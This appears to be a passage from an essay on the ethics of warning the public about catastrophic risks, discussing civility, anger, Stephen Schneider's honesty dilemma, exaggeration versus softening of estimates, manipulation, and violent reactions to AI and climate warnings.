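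Messina (2022), in *Ethics in Conversation*, replies that mere civility asks too little of speakers. Two sides could trade abuse for years without learning anything, and only chance would decide which prevailed. He wants speakers to presume good faith and answer the arguments people actually make. He also advises people to apply this standard to their own conduct instead of policing other people's, which keeps it from becoming another way to silence people. Mere civility also has a practical problem, because a newspaper reader who feels insulted can turn the page, whereas Williams's neighbours had to live alongside one another.

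Amy Olberding's *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019) draws on Confucius to argue that good manners acknowledge how much people depend on one another, and that practising them over the years makes people more considerate. The book covers settings from public debate to Thanksgiving dinner, where "Uncle Frank" makes offensive remarks, a problem described in Lambert's (2020) review, also titled *The Wrong of Rudeness*. Olberding admits to enjoying rudeness and treats it as a temptation. When she reflects on rudeness that felt like integrity, she finds "low motives, hypocrisy, and self-deception" mixed in. Olberding also thinks the powerless would suffer most if people dropped their manners, because people already interrupt housekeepers more readily than chief executives and would go on flattering the chief executives.

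MacLachlan agrees with much of this but thinks Olberding underestimates the burden politeness places on some people. Olberding cites the comedian Sarah Silverman, whose kind answer to a vicious tweet led its author to apologise. MacLachlan compares this with the case of the writer Lindy West, whose abuser had created an account impersonating her dead father. West responded with a furious, insulting essay, and the man emailed her an apology and donated money in her father's memory. Advisers had told West to say nothing, so the polite course for her would have been silence.

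One success on each side shows that either approach can work, but gives little evidence of how often. MacLachlan also describes the temptation to stay pleasant out of cowardice and call it charity, which Olberding neglects. People who share Soares's fears about AI but hedge at dinner with an official may recognise this temptation.

Martha Nussbaum objects to anger itself. She argues in her 2016 book that anger includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer, and that this wish makes no sense. Thomason's review of the book, also titled *Anger and Forgiveness*, quotes both parts of the argument. If the angry person thinks the offender's pain will repair the damage, that is "magical thinking", because nothing the offender suffers brings back what was lost. If the angry person wants to lower the offender's status, they are treating an injury as a contest over rank, which Nussbaum calls narcissistic.

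Nussbaum makes an exception for what she calls Transition-Anger. Prospect's *Anger and Forgiveness* gives its content as "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." Someone who writes in a letter, "I hope every one of you spends August in a top-floor flat" is asking for payback, while someone who writes, "You shelved these figures in March, so publish them now and open the library at night" is asking for something that would help. According to Boston Review's *Anger and the Politics of the Oppressed*, Nussbaum also concedes that the anger of oppressed people can show that they recognise a wrong and can move them to protest.

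Nussbaum's critics can answer that ordinary anger often involves no wish for payback. Tanesini's Camilla, who was angry at always having to cook, wanted her partner to admit the fault, and seeing him suffer wouldn't have satisfied her. They can also answer that caring about rank isn't narcissistic when the injury is being treated as an inferior. If they are right, Nussbaum's criticism applies to one common form of anger but not to apt anger of other kinds. Her question about what an angry demand would achieve is still a good one for anyone drafting a warning.

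### A licence that every side would claim

The blogger Scott Alexander argues for civility even when harshness works and the cause is good. In *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), he responds to an activist who told him that people who care about winning should use whatever weapons they have, including lies and insults. Alexander answers that everyone believes their enemies are evil people doing evil things, so a rule that permits abuse in a good cause permits everyone to use it. Catholics and Protestants who each felt entitled to persecute the other were both worse off than after they agreed to stop.

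Alexander thinks that norms no court enforces, such as the agreement not to spread malicious lies, survive because people prefer the company of those who follow them and punish the occasional cheat. If one side claims an exception, the other is more likely to claim it too, and the norm is hard to rebuild afterwards. The norm also limits the harm its followers do when they are mistaken. Alexander once thought that transgender people were making it up, but he opposed harassing anyone, so he left them alone, and he later learned he was wrong.

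The law can allow self-defence, even though both parties to a fight may claim it, because a court can find out who threw the first punch. A climate campaigner and an oil company's supporter who each think the other is endangering millions have no court to decide between them. Even if one of their causes really is good, each has to choose a rule for when a cause justifies incivility, knowing that the other will use it too.

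The argument applies only where there is a norm to protect. Alexander grants that liberal restraint needs some existing level of civilisation, and that Jews who resisted the Nazis nonviolently did not fare well. People whom the rules have never protected have less reason to keep them. The argument is also narrower than the essay's title suggests. Alexander objects to lies, insults and harassment, but his own essay is very sarcastic. A defence lawyer can be thoroughly unpleasant to a prosecution witness without breaking any rule of the court. Similarly, a blunt forecast of three hundred deaths breaks no rule that its critics would themselves want to keep.

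Activists have made a related case from their own experience. In her essay "Words for Cutting", which Carrier quotes at length, Katherine Cross accepts that some complaints about tone are attempts to silence activists, but objects to assuming that all are. "Sometimes an activist's rage is doing more harm than good," she writes, and sometimes the activist is "just being a jerk". Her examples of tone that deserves criticism include calls, even joking ones, for sexists to die.

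Carrier agrees about threats but worries that people will cite Cross whenever someone calls them a rude name. He adds that some speech is meant to keep up morale among people who already agree, so outsiders' dislike of it is no objection. That defence works for a private meeting, but a campaigner who posts the same speech publicly has chosen a wider audience and can't reasonably complain when it responds.

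### Schneider's double ethical bind

Avoiding insults is the easier part of what a warner owes the audience. In the summer of 1988, heat and drought in the United States put global warming on magazine covers. The climatologist Stephen Schneider was pleased, but he feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, the public would lose interest and scientists would lose some credibility. In *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988* (1988), he described a "double ethical bind". Scientists feel loyal to a method that requires them to state every uncertainty. They also want to prevent harm, which means reaching the public, but a twenty-second television spot that reaches 50 million people has no room for caveats.

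He put it more sharply to *Discover* magazine in 1989, in a passage that his opponents have quoted ever since. He said scientists are "ethically bound to the scientific method" and must include all their doubts, but they are also human beings who would like to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change, and for that they need public support and media coverage. He continued: "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements ..." He said no formula could resolve this conflict, and that each scientist must decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest". He then added, "I hope that means being both", a sentence that people leave out when they quote him.

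In 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted the passage in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society. He left out that last sentence and added one that Schneider had never said, "Scientists should consider stretching the truth". Schneider printed the full passage in reply and wrote that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration.

The invented line is indefensible, and the missing one changes the meaning. But a fair reader can still be uneasy about "we have to". According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, Schneider said he had meant the part about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature of dealing with the media. That can't be the whole explanation, because he had made the same point seriously in his 1988 editorial, where he wrote of "uneasy trade-offs among worthy but conflicting values". He seems to have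 thought the pressure to drop caveats was real and that scientists should resist it as well as they could.

He suggested two ways of doing so. One was to find metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. His favourite was a set of climatic dice on which warming replaces some of the cold faces with hot ones. If warming raises the number of hot faces from 40 out of 120 to 60, the chance of a hot summer rises from one in three to one in two. One hot summer proves very little, because it is only 1.5 times as likely with the altered dice, but eight in a row would be about 26 times as likely. A listener who understands this knows why the scientist is worried and why one hot summer doesn't settle the matter.

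Schneider's other remedy was to back up the short version with longer ones, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. This only helps if the versions agree. Someone who goes from the interview to the book should learn more without feeling tricked.

### One estimate, three sentences

Suppose the heat scientist thinks there is a 10 percent chance that, at some point in the next ten years, a single heatwave will kill more than a thousand people in the city. (This is a different and more uncertain forecast than the three hundred deaths a year.) The scientist could write:

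- **Plain statement:** "I think there is about a one in ten chance that a heatwave will kill more than a thousand people here within ten years."
- **Selective emphasis:** "Within ten years, a heatwave could kill more than a thousand people here."
- **Exaggeration:** "Within ten years, a heatwave will kill more than a thousand people here."

The plain statement is exactly as alarming as the scientist's belief. It also begins with "I think", so readers know the figure is a judgement. If the figure came from a model, the scientist should say that instead. Schneider urged scientists who give probabilities to explain which are objective, which are subjective and what supports them.

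The exaggerated sentence is a lie if the scientist believes the 10 percent figure. It is also unwise, since by the scientist's own estimate it has a 90 percent chance of turning out false. Someone who mistakenly believes the disaster is certain isn't lying, but may have been careless in forming that belief. The duty to be careful grows with the number of people who will hear the warning.

The sentence with "could" is harder to judge. It is true, but it would also be true if the chance were 1 percent or 90 percent. A reader who takes it to mean even odds will overestimate the danger fivefold. Every headline leaves something out, so omitting the number is dishonest only when the scientist expects readers to get the wrong idea and prefers that they do. A fair check is whether readers who learned the number would say "I assumed it was much more likely than that". If they would, the number belonged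 in the sentence, or at least in the next one.

#### Softening

Now suppose the scientist writes "some increase in summer deaths cannot be excluded" to seem reasonable, intending readers to believe something the scientist thinks is false. That is deceit by the same standard, and the only difference is that it understates the risk instead of exaggerating it. Scientific reticence is often more innocent, because a scientist who leaves out a process nobody can yet model may not know what to say about it.

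A serious argument for softening a warning is that a false, lower estimate can bring the listener closer to what the speaker believes is true. Suppose the speaker puts the chance of a catastrophe at 30 percent and the listener puts it at 1 percent. If the speaker says "30 percent", the listener dismisses the speaker as a crank and stays at 1 percent. If the speaker says "5 percent", the listener moves to 4 percent.

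But the same reasoning would permit exaggeration. A speaker whose audience halves every number it hears could justify doubling them all. Once listeners suspect that speakers adjust their figures for effect, the figures stop being informative, and the speakers who adjusted them have made it harder for everyone else to give a credible warning. An honest speaker can instead say, "I'd put it at 30 percent. Many of my colleagues would say 5, and 5 is already high enough to justify the tests I'm asking for."

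That speaker has made a moderate case without hiding anything. Speaking gently, starting with a smaller danger that one also believes in, and declining to give a number are honest too. Soares's complaint about hedging applies most strongly to people who are asked directly what they fear and give an answer they don't believe.

### Frightening people without manipulating them

A warning can be accurate and still be manipulative. The philosopher Robert Noggle argues that manipulators try to make people believe, want or feel something that isn't fitting by the manipulators' own standards. On this view, frightening someone isn't manipulative in itself, since fear can fit a real danger.

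A fear appeal goes wrong when the speaker tries to cause more fear than the danger warrants, or to direct it at the wrong thing. Suppose nearly all the people at risk in the city are old and live alone. A poster of a dead toddler would frighten young parents, who have little to fear, and leave the widow on the top floor thinking the warning was for somebody else, even if every fact in the small print were correct. A false deadline ("sign by midnight or it will be too late") is manipulative for a similar reason, because it is meant to stop people from taking until tomorrow to think.

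One rough check is whether the speaker could explain the technique to the audience without spoiling its effect. A speaker could say, "I showed you a photograph of one victim because three hundred is hard to imagine, and she is typical of the people who die," and the photograph would still work. Admitting "I chose a child because you would have cared less about an old man" would mostly spoil the effect. The check can fail, since some audiences would happily accept a manipulative campaign for a cause they support, and people can resent an honest one.

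Respecting the audience's judgement also means leaving them room to use it. Schneider wanted scientists to say openly that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions, while what to do about it is a choice about values. A heat scientist can recommend cooling centres, but presenting them in the letter as something the data require hides the fact that the council could reasonably ask what else the money would buy.

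Finally, fear is unpleasant, and for some people much worse. A speaker who isn't asking an already frightened audience to do anything should have another good reason to frighten them further, such as giving them time to prepare or answering their questions.

### When a listener turns to violence

Some listeners may take a warning of mass death as a reason to hurt whoever they think is causing it. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several cases involving the climate or AI. In each, the evidence that the event happened is stronger than the evidence connecting it to anyone's rhetoric.

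In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices because of an alleged threat. Wired reported that the company suspected a man who had been associated with Stop AI, a protest group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Stop AI said that he had assaulted one of its members, and that it had expelled him and warned the police.

On 3 January 2026 a fire on a cable bridge in Berlin cut off electricity to about 45,000 households, some of them for days, in freezing weather. A letter in the name of a far-left "Volcano Group" claimed responsibility and denounced fossil fuels and the energy that AI data centres consume. Police treated the fire as arson and the letter as genuine. The letter is evidence of how the attackers wanted to justify themselves, but it can't show that a particular speech or article persuaded them, or that milder language from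 climate campaigners would have stopped them.

Then in April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt, and police arrested a 20-year-old man that morning at OpenAI's headquarters. Federal prosecutors alleged he was carrying a document that discussed human extinction from AI and named executives. His lawyer said he had been in a mental health crisis. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the most advanced AI development, condemned the attack and said the man had posted on its public chat server. If the prosecutors are right, fear of extinction was part of his motive. It would still be unclear where he got that fear, since many people, including Altman himself, have warned that AI could end humanity.

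In the United States, under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government may punish someone for advocating violence only if the speech is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. People can reasonably hold themselves to a stricter standard, but that standard can't rule out everything that might move a violent person to act. A post that millions of people see will reach some who are dangerous, and an engineer who finds that a dam is about to fail has to say so even if somebody might attack its owner.

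In these cases the danger comes more from the severity of the warning than from rudeness. "This company will probably kill your children" can suggest violence to a disturbed listener even if the speaker says it politely. Toning down the estimate would be dishonest, so the speaker has to address the inference from the warning to violence. That inference usually depends on believing that an attack would work and that nothing else could. A speaker can explain why burning down an executive's house would be wrong, wouldn't stop the industry, and would discredit the people trying to stop it. The speaker can also give people something lawful to do.

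The title of Alexander's later essay, *Be Nice, At Least Until You Can Coordinate Meanness* (2016), is a useful rule here. Societies sometimes have to be harsh, as when officials refuse to return a licence to a man who has driven drunk ten times and promises not to do it again. The harshness should come from a process that people have agreed on, not from whoever is angriest. A campaign can ask the state to shut a company down without encouraging anyone to frighten its staff.

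Hostile language adds to the risk of threats and violence, and speakers could easily avoid it. A speaker who publishes an engineer's address, or calls the engineer a murderer who deserves whatever happens, tells the audience nothing about the danger the warning concerns. Speakers with large followings also find out when their followers start sending threats. After that, they can't claim that they didn't foresee more threats, and they should tell their followers to stop. The person who sends a threat or throws a bottle is still responsible for doing so.

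### Before objecting to someone's tone

A listener owes something too, including a moment's thought about what the objection is for. Robison-Greene (2021), in *Civility, Testimonial Injustice, and Commitment to Philosophy*, notes that even a demand for "rationality" may be tone policing by people whom others have always listened to. Five questions catch most of the ways in which a complaint about tone goes wrong:

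1. Can I state the warning in a form that the speaker would accept, and have I said what I think of it?
2. Which words do I object to? If the trouble is the number of deaths, I disagree with the claim and should say why.
3. Can I rewrite the offending sentence so that it keeps the claim and loses the fault? If I can't, I may be objecting to the claim after all.
4. Would I mind the same tone from someone on my own side?
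5. Will I go on discussing the danger if the speaker refuses to change a word?

Someone facing threats or abuse can leave. In an emergency, it makes sense to get out of the building first and complain about the shouting later.

If a council member applies this test to the harshest version of the heat letter, "heat will kill about three hundred people a year" passes, though unwelcome, and "cowards" does not. The council member could then write back, "I've read your figures, and I think the library should stay open at night from June. You called us cowards for doing nothing about this since March, but two of us voted to act in April and lost. I'd like you to correct that. Can you come on Tuesday and explain the forecast?"
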